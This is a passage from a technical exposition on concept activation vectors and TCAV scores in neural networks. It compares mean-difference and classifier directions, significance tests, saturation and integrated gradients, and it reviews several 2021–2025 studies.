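On new images, half with the object and half without, the standard classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and those trained on false positives averaged 74%. The mean cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the standard classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

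The accuracy figures support the basic point well, since an analyst who saw only the 74% would have no reason to suspect that the positive examples were all wrong. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence. The procedure picks images on the positive side of the first direction, and both classifiers use the same negatives, so the two directions would be somewhat similar even if the first represented horses well. Some false positives may also share real features with the object. Cows, like horses, have four legs and a coat, so a direction that responds to those features still partly represents horses.

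Changing the background is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that lacked the object, and called the accuracy on these altered images *hard accuracy*. In five repeats of the experiment, the standard classifiers averaged 83% on normal images and 55% on the altered ones, barely above guessing. This supports their interpretation better than the cosine similarity does, but the pasted images are also unnatural inputs for the network, which could explain part of the drop.

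They compared several ways of finding a direction. One used the outlines of objects as training data, so the direction had to respond where the object was. Another averaged this direction with the standard one. They also fitted a *pooled* version of every method, which allows only one weight per channel. A CAV normally has a separate weight for each channel at each position in the image, so it can learn, for instance, that a bright top-left corner predicts buildings.

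| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Fitted to outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
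| Classifier and outlines averaged, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Accuracy and hard accuracy rank the methods quite differently, with the outline-based directions lowest on normal accuracy and highest on hard accuracy. Their best hard accuracy is still only 61%, which suggests that the test is very hard or that this layer doesn't represent many of the objects linearly. Pooling improved both accuracies for every method in the table and left far fewer weights to fit.

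The *segmentation score* measures how much of the evidence for an object comes from the object itself. At each position $(h,w)$ of the layer's grid, the direction contributes

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c} v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w}$$

where $c$ runs over the channels, $z$ is the activation, and $b$ is the classifier's constant, spread evenly over the $H \times W$ positions. These contributions add up to the classifier's output for the image. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline, averaged over images. By this measure, only 16% of the positive evidence in the standard classifiers fell on the object. That sounds damning, but evidence spread evenly over an image would score exactly the fraction of the image that the object covers, and many of these objects are small. The differences between methods mean more than the absolute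 numbers.

*Augmentation robustness* measures how little a direction responds to a change that should not matter, such as flipping the image or replacing its background. If the change alters the activations by $\Delta z$ and the direction has length 1, then

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\lVert \Delta z \rVert}$$

A direction perpendicular to every such change scores 1. But a random direction in a large layer is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction. In a layer with 10,000 activations, it would score about 0.99 on average, roughly as well as the best methods in the table, even though it represents nothing. Robustness is useful for comparing directions that already detect the concept, but a high robustness score isn't enough to show that a direction detects it.

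The CAVs may still have partly captured their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used the "dog" direction to calculate TCAV scores for all 1,000 ResNet50 classes on images that contain dogs. Whichever method had produced the direction, the scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and mostly near 0.5 for other classes. Several late layers, however, showed no clear peak for dog breeds. The researchers attribute this to poorly aligned directions, since a linear classifier usually separates concepts more easily in later layers. The common practice of choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore lead to one of the worse layers for a TCAV test.

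### How the examples determine the direction

The other problem is that a CAV depends on the examples chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed their $1/N$ rule for the variance of a CAV on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text. Their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed and varies only the negatives, so the direction converges to a limit that depends on those concept examples and on the pool of negatives.

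Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the average and spread of the mean-difference direction when both sets are random samples. If the activations with and without the concept have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, and there are $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_+ - \mu_- \qquad \text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

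A direction estimated from few labels is less accurate. In the earlier example with 100 noisy units, the ideal direction gives 84% accuracy. Each entry of the true mean difference is 0.2, but with 10 examples per class the sampling error of each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The estimated direction is therefore mostly noise, and its accuracy on new photographs is about 66%. Accuracy rises to about 76% with 50 examples per class and is close to the ideal with 1,000. Even the direction from 10 examples per class beats the best single unit here, because every unit has the same small shift. If one unit had most of the signal, picking that unit would be a better use of so few labels.

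The mean difference and the classifier direction are more closely related than they look. Schnoor and colleagues consider ridge regression, which fits the labels with a linear function and adds a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for large weights. With activations as the columns of a matrix $X$ and $n$ examples, its solution is

$$v_{\text{ridge}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{n} X X^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \frac{X y}{\sqrt{n}}$$

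When the penalty $\lambda$ is large, the term $\lambda I$ dominates the bracket, so the inverse is close to $I/\lambda$. The classifier's weight vector is then roughly proportional to $Xy$, the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the others. If the two groups are the same size, this vector points along the difference between their means. A weak penalty lets the classifier also use correlations between units. For example, it can give weight to a unit with no concept signal because that unit helps cancel noise in another.

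Whether the mean difference or a linear classifier works better depends on how many labels the analyst has. In Wenkmann and Garreau's test on tabular data, the mean difference had the lowest variance for any given computing time. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found it accurate with small training sets, but extra data didn't improve it, whereas the classifier kept improving up to 250 examples per class. They explain that if 99 of 100 horse images show pasture, the one image without pasture barely changes the average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

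More data can't fix a poor choice of negatives. In the formula for $\mathbb{E}[v]$, moving the mean of the negatives moves the expected direction by the same amount the opposite way. Consider a layer with one unit for rulers and one for skin. Lesion photographs with rulers have mean activations $(1, 0.8)$. Everyday photographs, which show little skin, have mean activations $(0, 0.1)$, so using them as negatives gives the direction $(1, 0.7)$, which weights skin nearly as heavily as rulers. Lesion photographs without rulers have mean activations $(0, 0.8)$, so using them gives $(1, 0)$, the direction the auditor wanted. Both directions would detect rulers well on test sets that resemble their training data.

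Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and test a worst case. For ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, they searched for a CAV that pushed the concept sensitivities of three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance. By changing the chosen signs, they could shift the sensitivities and the TCAV scores that depend on them. This shows that someone who controls the direction can control the explanation, but it doesn't measure how often an honest analyst would get a badly misleading result. The background experiment of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues is more informative about that, because nobody in it was trying to mislead.

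### Strong and weak activations along the same direction

So far, each example has had one activation vector. Transformers have one for every token of a text or patch of an image, so an analyst also has to decide how to turn many readings along $v$ into a single answer. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that this decision matters a great deal.

Goldberg and colleagues measured $v \cdot a$ for individual tokens in image and text models, using data in which people had marked where each concept occurs. Most values were ambiguous. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept scored as high as the top 2% of tokens from examples without it. These high-scoring tokens, which they call SuperActivators, were spread widely, however, and most images with a concept contained at least one.

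The natural detector is then the single highest reading in the example. This detector was compared with other ways of using the activations, using linear classifier directions in Llama 3.2, an open model that takes both images and text. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Reading | Everyday photographs (COCO) | Emotions in text (GoEmotions) |
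|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Average over tokens | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Summary token for the whole example | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Last token | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.69 | 0.25 |

On the photographs, the best and worst ways of using a direction differ by 0.47. In AxBench, switching between a probe and a mean difference changed the AUROC by 0.002. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but many disappointing results for concept directions are probably due more to how the analyst combined the readings than to how they fitted the vector.

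Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether weaker readings improve detection by gradually lowering the threshold to admit more of the tokens inside a concept. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of these tokens exceeded the threshold. Lowering it further made detection worse because it also let in noise. For SAE features, however, the threshold barely affected the results, probably because SAE training already forces most readings to zero.

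Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between tokens. Let $s_i$ be the reading of token $i$ along $v$, and suppose that an attention head both looks for $v$ and writes along it. In their simplified model, one layer updates the readings to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the writing and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. This share grows with $s_i s_j$, so a token with a high reading pays more attention to other high tokens and gains more from them. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap between any two different readings grows at every layer. When a few readings lie far above the rest, gaps near the top grow fastest. After many layers attention settles on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high ones shrink again,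 so the useful separation occurs before that point.

They found heads of roughly this kind for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling those heads narrowed the gap between the top readings and the rest more than disabling random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens start with higher readings. It also depends on attention, so it gives no reason to expect the same concentration in convolutional networks such as ResNet50.

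## Combining a concept direction with the gradient

Detecting rulers doesn't show that the melanoma score depends on them, so TCAV computes the concept sensitivity, $S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$, which is the dot product of the gradient and the concept direction. We can therefore work out exactly what the direction contributes. The direction that detects a concept best is often the wrong one to combine with a gradient, which is a problem for common practice.

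### What the projection keeps

For a direction $v$ of length 1, we can split any gradient $g$ into a part along $v$ and a remainder $g_\perp$ that is perpendicular to it:

$$g = (g \cdot v)\,v + g_\perp$$

The concept sensitivity $S = g \cdot v$ depends only on the part of the gradient along $v$. In the earlier three-unit example, the gradient was $(0.5, -1, 3)$, the direction was $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $S$ was 2.7. The part along $v$ accounts for 71% of the gradient's squared length, and the projection discards the remainder, $(-1.12, -1, 0.84)$. That percentage is unusually high. In a layer of 10,000 units, a random direction captures on average one ten-thousandth of the squared length.

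Once the auditor has $v$, the sensitivity therefore adds no information about the network beyond the gradient. It lets the auditor name one component of the gradient, but the name is only as accurate as the direction. If $v$ mixes rulers with lighting, 2.7 is still a correct derivative, but it measures sensitivity to the mixture rather than to rulers alone.

The mean-difference direction makes this especially clear. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations with and without the concept. Then

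$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \nabla h(a) \cdot \mu_+ - \nabla h(a) \cdot \mu_-$$

This direction doesn't require training a classifier. If it keeps its original length, $S$ estimates, to first order, how much the score would change if the activations moved by the average difference between photographs with and without rulers. Scaling the direction to length 1 loses this meaning, because $S$ then no longer depends on how far the concept shifts the activations.

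### What the classifier adds

We can derive the classifier direction exactly in the setting of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Suppose the activations in both groups follow normal distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at $a$ is

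$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu_+)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_-)$$

When we multiply this out, the two terms $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a$ cancel. Only a linear function of $a$ and a constant remain, and the weights of the linear function are

$$v_{\text{classifier}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Logistic regression uses a linear function to model the same log ratio, so with enough data it finds the same direction. In this setting, the classifier therefore only reweights the mean difference by the inverse covariance.

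If the units are uncorrelated, the reweighting divides each entry of the mean difference by that unit's variance. Suppose a ruler raises two units by 1 each, and their variances are 4 and 0.25. The mean difference is $(1, 1)$, but the classifier direction is $(0.25, 4)$, so the unit with lower variance gets 16 times the weight. This makes sense for detecting a ruler, because a shift of 1 is easier to notice in a unit that varies less. But the ruler moves both units equally far, so the reweighting has no justification for estimating how a ruler changes the score.

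*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier and the mean difference as two regressions. The classifier predicts the label from the activations, while the mean difference comes from predicting each activation from the label. The mean difference is closer to what an auditor needs because it describes how the concept changes the layer. The idea comes from neuroimaging, where Haufe and colleagues argued in 2014 that the weights of a linear decoder combine the signal of interest with unrelated activity.

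### A two-unit example

The reweighting does more damage when units are correlated. Let $c$ be $+1$ if a photograph contains a ruler and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $d$ be $+1$ for bright lighting and $-1$ for dim. Both values are equally common, and $c$ and $d$ are independent. A layer has two units:

$$a_1 = c + d \qquad a_2 = d$$

The average of $a_1$ is 1 with a ruler and $-1$ without one, and the average of $a_2$ is 0 in both cases. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, so the mean-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. Adding a ruler without changing the lighting also moves the activations in this direction.

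The classifier direction is $(1, -1)$, because $a_1 - a_2 = c$ detects rulers perfectly. A threshold on $a_1$ alone is right only 75% of the time, since $a_1$ is 0 whenever $c$ and $d$ differ. The formula gives the same answer, with one adjustment. Within each group the two units move in lockstep, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. We can use the covariance of all the photographs together, which gives the same direction as $\Sigma$ whenever $\Sigma$ does have an inverse:

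$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that the melanoma score is $a_2$. It depends on lighting but not on rulers, and its gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every photograph. With the classifier direction scaled to length 1, the concept sensitivity is always $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$, so the TCAV score is 0. An auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers consistently lower the melanoma score. The mean-difference direction gives the correct sensitivity of 0.

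The false finding arises because a step along $(1, -1)$ lowers $a_2$, which represents lighting. The step leads towards photographs with more ruler and less light, and the reduced light lowers the score.

Regularisation shrinks this error in the sensitivity but doesn't correct the TCAV score. Adding a ridge penalty $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix changes the classifier direction to $(1 + \lambda, -1)$. With $\lambda = 9$ the sensitivity is only about $-0.10$, but it is negative for every photograph, so the TCAV score is still 0.

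The mean difference also has a weakness, because it needs the concept to be independent of everything else. Suppose that rulers appear more often in bright photographs, so that $c$ and $d$ have a correlation of 0.5. The average of $d$ is then 0.5 with a ruler and $-0.5$ without one, and the mean difference becomes proportional to $(1.5, 0.5)$. Scaled to length 1, it gives a sensitivity of 0.32 for the same score, with a TCAV score of 1. The classifier direction is still $(1, -1)$ and gives $-0.71$. Two analysts who applied these two methods to the same network and photographs would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be wrong. Regressing the activations on $c$ and $d$ jointly would recover $(1, 0)$, but this requires the analyst to label the lighting as well.

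The table adds two outputs that do depend on rulers. The second column gives the change in the output when $c$ rises by 1 and the lighting stays the same.

| Output | True effect of $c$ | Classifier direction | Mean difference, independent | Mean difference, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| $a_1 + a_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.26 |
| $a_1 - a_2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.63 |

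Sensitivity along the classifier direction can also be 0 when the output depends on the concept. The output $a_1 + a_2$ equals $c + 2d$, so it rises with rulers, but the contributions of ruler and lighting to its sensitivity cancel.

A more general problem with classifier directions is that the TCAV score depends on how each unit's activation is scaled. For example, the output $a_1 + 2a_2$ has gradient $(1, 2)$, so the classifier direction $(1, -1)$ gives a negative sensitivity and a TCAV score of 0. If we double the second unit's activation and halve its weight in the output, the network computes the same output for every photograph, but the gradient becomes $(1, 1)$ and the classifier direction becomes $(1, -0.5)$. The sensitivity is then positive, and the TCAV score is 1.

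Multiplying a unit's activation by $\gamma$ divides its gradient by $\gamma$. It also multiplies the unit's entry in the mean difference by $\gamma$, so the product of entry and gradient is unchanged. Pahde and colleagues prove that the unit's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression is instead divided by $\gamma$, so the product of weight and gradient is divided by $\gamma^2$. Scaling the direction to length 1 afterwards can't fix this, because it doesn't change the sign of $S$. Activations have no natural scale, so this seems a strong reason to prefer the mean difference for measuring dependence.

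### Tests on trained networks

Pahde and colleagues first checked the argument on simulated data much like the two-unit example. The concept shifts only the first unit. Both units have independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and further noise of variance 1 moves them together along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. They proved that training then favours a classifier whose second weight, relative to the first, is

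$$-\frac{\sin\tau \cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

The inverse-covariance formula gives this result. At $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the weight is $-0.83$ and the direction is about 40° away from the concept. As $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, the weight approaches $-1$, as in the two-unit example. They then built an output that ignored the concept and varied the angle of the noise. The mean-difference direction gave a sensitivity of 0 at every angle, while the sensitivity for a support vector machine changed with the angle.

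To find how a concept changes the activations in real networks, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, and brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a collection of children's hand X-rays. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, with every other part chosen at random. The difference in activations within a pair is the concept's true direction for that image.

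In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the mean difference was closer to the true directions than a support vector machine's direction at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. The classifier directions got worse quickly when some labels were wrong, whereas the mean difference barely changed. A method that splits the activations into recurring parts without using labels produced one direction that was better than the support vector machine's but worse than the mean difference. An analyst would have to inspect the method's directions to find that one.

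The birds also allow a test of TCAV scores, because a network can only tell the classes apart by their defining parts. Pahde and colleagues measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5, so the best possible result is a distance of 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network, the mean difference reached that maximum on average over the ten classes. The classifier directions fell short, even though most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new images. For some wing concepts in VGG16, negative contributions from irrelevant parts of the image outweighed the positive contributions from the wing, so the overall sensitivity had the wrong sign.

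This test measures distance from 0.5, so it counts a consistently wrong sign as a perfect result. It also includes no bird part that the network ignores, so it can't reveal false alarms. And because the other parts of each bird are random, the concept is independent of them, which is when the mean difference should work.

In a different experiment, Pahde and colleagues tested whether the directions are good enough to change what a network uses. They retrained networks with an extra penalty, $(\nabla h(a) \cdot v)^2$, which discourages sensitivity along $v$. If $v$ represents the timestamp, the retrained network should stop relying on timestamps. They then tested the networks on images that all had the artefact. The table gives the accuracy on these images, and for classifier directions it gives the best result among four kinds (lasso, ridge, logistic regression and support vector machine).

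| Network | Timestamp: no correction | Timestamp: best classifier | Timestamp: mean difference | Brightness: no correction | Brightness: best classifier | Brightness: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

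The mean difference was far better in one case, VGG16 with timestamps. It reduced the share of relevance on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the best classifier direction reduced it only to 54%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. In the other seven cases, the advantage of the mean difference was between −0.01 and 0.05, and the choice of direction mattered much less than whether a correction was made at all.

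For real band-aids in ISIC 2019, the choice of direction hardly affected accuracy. VGG16 reached 0.79 with the mean difference and 0.78 with the best classifier direction, up from 0.75. In an earlier version of the work, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), the mean difference did clearly worse than logistic regression for brightness in ResNet18 (0.67 versus 0.74), possibly because other useful signals were correlated with the artefact.

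Pahde and colleagues recommend the mean difference for measuring sensitivity and correcting networks, and a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present. The evidence supports this advice, though the size of the benefit varies a lot between networks.

### When different directions agree

The "dog" experiment of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggests that the choice of direction can matter even less in ordinary use. TCAV scores from classifier, mean-difference and outline-based directions were strongly correlated across the 1,000 classes, and most of the remaining difference looked like a small constant shift. This shift mostly disappeared with pooled directions.

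A shortage of examples can explain part of this agreement, because a classifier needs enough data to learn the covariance before the covariance can mislead it. Their classifier and mean-difference directions were almost identical with 10 training images, but differed more with 50. The earlier formula for a perfectly separating direction, $v = Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} y$, shows why. In a very large layer, a few activation vectors are often nearly perpendicular to one another once the overall mean is subtracted. If they also have similar lengths, $ZZ^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. If the groups are also of equal size, $v$ then points roughly along the mean difference, as it does with a strong ridge penalty.

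The constant shift leaves the ranking of classes intact, so an analyst who asks which classes respond most to dogs would get nearly the same answer from any of these directions. But the usual significance test compares each score with 0.5, so a shift of a few points could make an irrelevant class look significant.

Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because every direction could have picked up the same background feature from the dog photographs. We don't know how much ResNet50 actually depends on "dog", although it is reasonable to assume that dog breeds should respond more than other classes.

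### From sensitivities to a TCAV score

Even with a perfect concept direction, turning the sensitivities into a TCAV score loses information. The loss is greatest at the last layer before the output, where the class score is $h(a) = w \cdot a + b$ and every photograph has the same sensitivity, $S = w \cdot v$. The TCAV score keeps only the sign of $S$, so it is either 0 or 1 for the whole class. But $S$ is most reliable at this layer, because moving any distance $t$ along $v$ changes the class score by exactly $tS$.

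With two classes, the sign of $S$ is still the same for every photograph when we use the class probability instead of the raw score. If $p$ is the probability of melanoma and $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights of the two classes, the gradient is $p(1-p)(w_1 - w_0)$. Only the positive factor $p(1-p)$ varies between photographs, and it changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) state the linear case in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They also found that dataset-level scores of this kind moved steadily further from neutral at layers closer to the output, which they explain by the remaining part of the network becoming more nearly linear. An auditor who sees the TCAV score for rulers rise from 0.7 at a middle layer to 1.0 at a late one therefore shouldn't assume that rulers matter more at the late layer. The extreme scores that Rahman and colleagues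 found are less informative for the same reason.

This could also explain an odd result in the bird experiment, where every kind of direction got a perfect score in ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues attribute it to sensitivities spread over the whole image. But in the standard ResNet18, the last block feeds an average and then a single weighted sum. If they fitted the directions to that block's output, any direction, even a random one, would almost certainly have scored a perfect 0.5.

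At earlier layers the gradient varies, and TCAV loses information mainly because it counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. Suppose one concept has a sensitivity of 0.001 in all 100 photographs of a class, and another has a sensitivity of 5 in 60 photographs and −0.1 in the other 40. The TCAV scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the first concept looks more important, even though its average sensitivity is 0.001 and the second concept's is 2.96.

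Averaging $S$ over the class keeps the size. With a mean-difference direction, it also simplifies the calculation:

$$\text{average of } S = (\text{average gradient}) \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Computing the average sensitivity takes only three averages and a dot product. It uses the same gradients, activations and labels as more elaborate concept scores, so it is a natural baseline for them. However, if $S$ is 5 in half the photographs and −5 in the other half, the average is zero even though the network clearly responds to the concept. A TCAV score of 0.5 can hide the same response. Reporting the average absolute value of $S$ alongside its average would show it.

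### Taking a step instead of a slope

A gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. If the output were $\max(0, a_1 - 1)$ and $a_1$ were 0, the gradient would be zero, although raising $a_1$ by 3 would raise the output by 2. For this reason, Pfau and colleagues proposed Robust CAV, which takes a step of length $\alpha$ along the direction and measures the actual change in the class probability:

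$$s(x) = h(a + \alpha v) - h(a)$$

The researchers tested Robust CAV on a network trained to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had raised the contrast of the cancerous images so that the network would learn contrast as a cue. To measure each test image's true sensitivity to contrast, they changed its contrast by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. Robust CAV correctly ranked two images by this sensitivity 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the gradient-based method and 50% for guessing. On a set of clothing images with artificial textures, Robust CAV was right 64% of the time and the gradient-based method 53%.

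The 92% and 45% exaggerate the difference, because they come from the layer where the gradient method did worst. At three other layers, the gradient method was right 68–70% of the time and Robust CAV 83–91%.

The network's curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining gap either. When Pfau and colleagues increased the step from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average change in probability rose tenfold each time, as it would for a nearly linear function. Even the step of 0.1, which should be close to a derivative, ranked 81% of pairs correctly at the layer where the gradient method ranked 45% correctly.

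A more likely explanation is how they scored the gradient method. They describe its score as the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction, which divides out the gradient's length. An image whose prediction hardly responds to anything can then rank as high as one whose prediction responds strongly. The plain dot product $\nabla h(a) \cdot v$ keeps the length and might have done nearly as well as the step, but they don't report that comparison.

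Their measurements also show a limit of every method that uses a single direction. A concept can change the activations differently in different photographs, and no single $v$ can represent all of these changes. They measured how well one shared direction could reproduce the activation changes caused by altering each image's contrast or texture. The score was 24–44% for textures and 37–84% for contrast, depending on the layer.

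Pfau and colleagues' other change, to the significance test, may be more useful. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of the concept examples and refitted the direction, then accepted a concept only if its score was more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones. They checked for false positives using concepts and classes that should be unrelated, such as textures and great white sharks. The original TCAV procedure found a significant effect in every test. The table shows the contributions of the score and the test separately for the shark example, before any correction for multiple testing.

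| Significance test | False alarms, Robust CAV score | False alarms, TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the test. The false alarms are presumed, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

The two-unit example shows one way the t-test can fail. Suppose that, in the independent case, the output equals $a_2$ and a mean-difference direction is fitted to 50 photographs with rulers and 50 without. If 29 of the 50 ruler photographs happen to be bright, the usual procedure keeps those 50 and draws new photographs without rulers for each refit. In about 84% of refits, fewer than 29 of the new photographs are bright, so the direction points slightly towards bright lighting and the TCAV score is 1. In the rest, the score is 0. The average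 score over 500 refits is therefore about 0.84, and a t-test would give a highly significant difference from 0.5, although the output does not depend on rulers. The test fails because the refits measure the variation from the negative examples but not from the concept examples.

Shuffling the labels avoids this error, but the test has no statistical power when the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Every direction, shuffled or not, then scores either 0 or 1, so the real direction can never be more extreme than the shuffled ones. The test therefore rejects every concept, including those the network relies on.

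### Tampering with the concept examples

Schnoor and colleagues showed that whoever controls the concept direction can control the explanation, and an attacker can gain that control by altering only the concept examples. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed each pixel of the concept images by at most 8 parts in 255 to move the images' activations towards those of unrelated images. Their attack worked even though they scored concepts by average sensitivity instead of counting signs, so keeping the magnitudes does not prevent it.

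After the attack, stripes no longer appeared to matter for zebras. This held in two networks other than the one used to design the changes. Conversely, moving pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture made "corgi" appear important for the class "honeycomb".

In terms of the mean difference, the attack shifts $\mu_+$ and leaves every gradient unchanged. The attacker needs access to the concept images, so the attack is mainly a concern when the network's developer supplies them to the auditor. In that case, the auditor can refit the direction to images from an independent source and compare the two sensitivities.

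## Relevance and integrated gradients compared with concept sensitivity

Concept sensitivity measures how the melanoma score would change if a photograph contained slightly more of the ruler concept. The auditor may also want to know how much a ruler contributed to the score the network gave. These can be very different, because a network may be highly sensitive to rulers on a photograph without one. Relevance scores measure contribution, usually for single units, but we can also calculate them along a concept direction.

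### Contribution along a direction

For a direction $v$ of length 1, the projection $v \cdot a$ measures how much of the concept the activation contains. Multiplying it by the concept sensitivity gives the equivalent of activation times gradient:

$$r_v = (v \cdot a)\,(\nabla h(a) \cdot v)$$

Suppose two photographs both have a sensitivity of 0.5, but their projections are 3 and 0. The concept contributes 1.5 to the first photograph's score and nothing to the second's. TCAV treats them identically because both sensitivities are positive.

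The contribution can be larger than the whole score. In the earlier three-unit example, the activation was $(4, 1, 0)$, the direction $v$ was $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the sensitivity was 2.7. The projection is 2.4, so the concept contributes $2.4 \times 2.7 = 6.48$, although the relevances of the three units add up to only 1. The part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ contributes −5.48. Both numbers are correct for this way of dividing the activation, but neither is an ordinary share of the score.

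The analyst should also choose a reference activation $a'$, called a baseline, and replace $v \cdot a$ with $v \cdot (a - a')$, because photographs without rulers rarely have a projection of exactly 0. If their average projection is 2, a photograph with a projection of 3 is only 1 above that average, and at a sensitivity of 0.5 the ruler contributes 0.5 instead of 1.5.

When concept directions overlap, there is no unique way to divide the score between them. Let the score be $a_1$ and the activation $(3, 4)$, with $(1, 0)$ as the ruler direction and $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the lighting direction. Measured separately, the ruler contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$ and lighting contributes $5 \times 0.6 = 3$, for a total of 6, but the score is only 3. If we instead write the activation as a weighted sum of the two directions, it is 5 times the lighting direction plus 0 times the ruler direction, so lighting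 gets all 3 points and the ruler gets none. If the lighting direction were $(0, 1)$, the same calculation would give all 3 points to the ruler. The ruler's contribution therefore depends on which other concepts the analyst includes.

### Saturation

The gradient can be close to zero even when a concept matters a lot, a problem known as *saturation*. Let $u$ be the amount of the ruler concept, and let the probability of melanoma be $\sigma(u - 4)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Without a ruler, $u = 0$ and the probability is 1.8%. With a ruler, $u = 8$ and the probability is 98.2%, so the ruler raises the probability by 96 percentage points. But the slope at $u = 8$ is only 0.018, so activation times gradient gives the ruler a contribution of only 0.14.

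Using the raw score $u - 4$ instead of the probability would fix this example but not every case, because units inside the network can saturate too. If the raw score were $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both units were at 1, the gradient would be zero for both, even though the score depends only on them.

*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the activation:

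$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i - a'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\, dt$$

In the ruler example, the average slope between $u = 0$ and $u = 8$ is about 0.12, and $8 \times 0.12$ gives the full 0.96. The values for all units add up to $h(a) - h(a')$, because together they integrate the rate at which the output changes along the line. In practice, a computer approximates the integral using the gradients at a few dozen points.

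### Integrated gradients along a CAV

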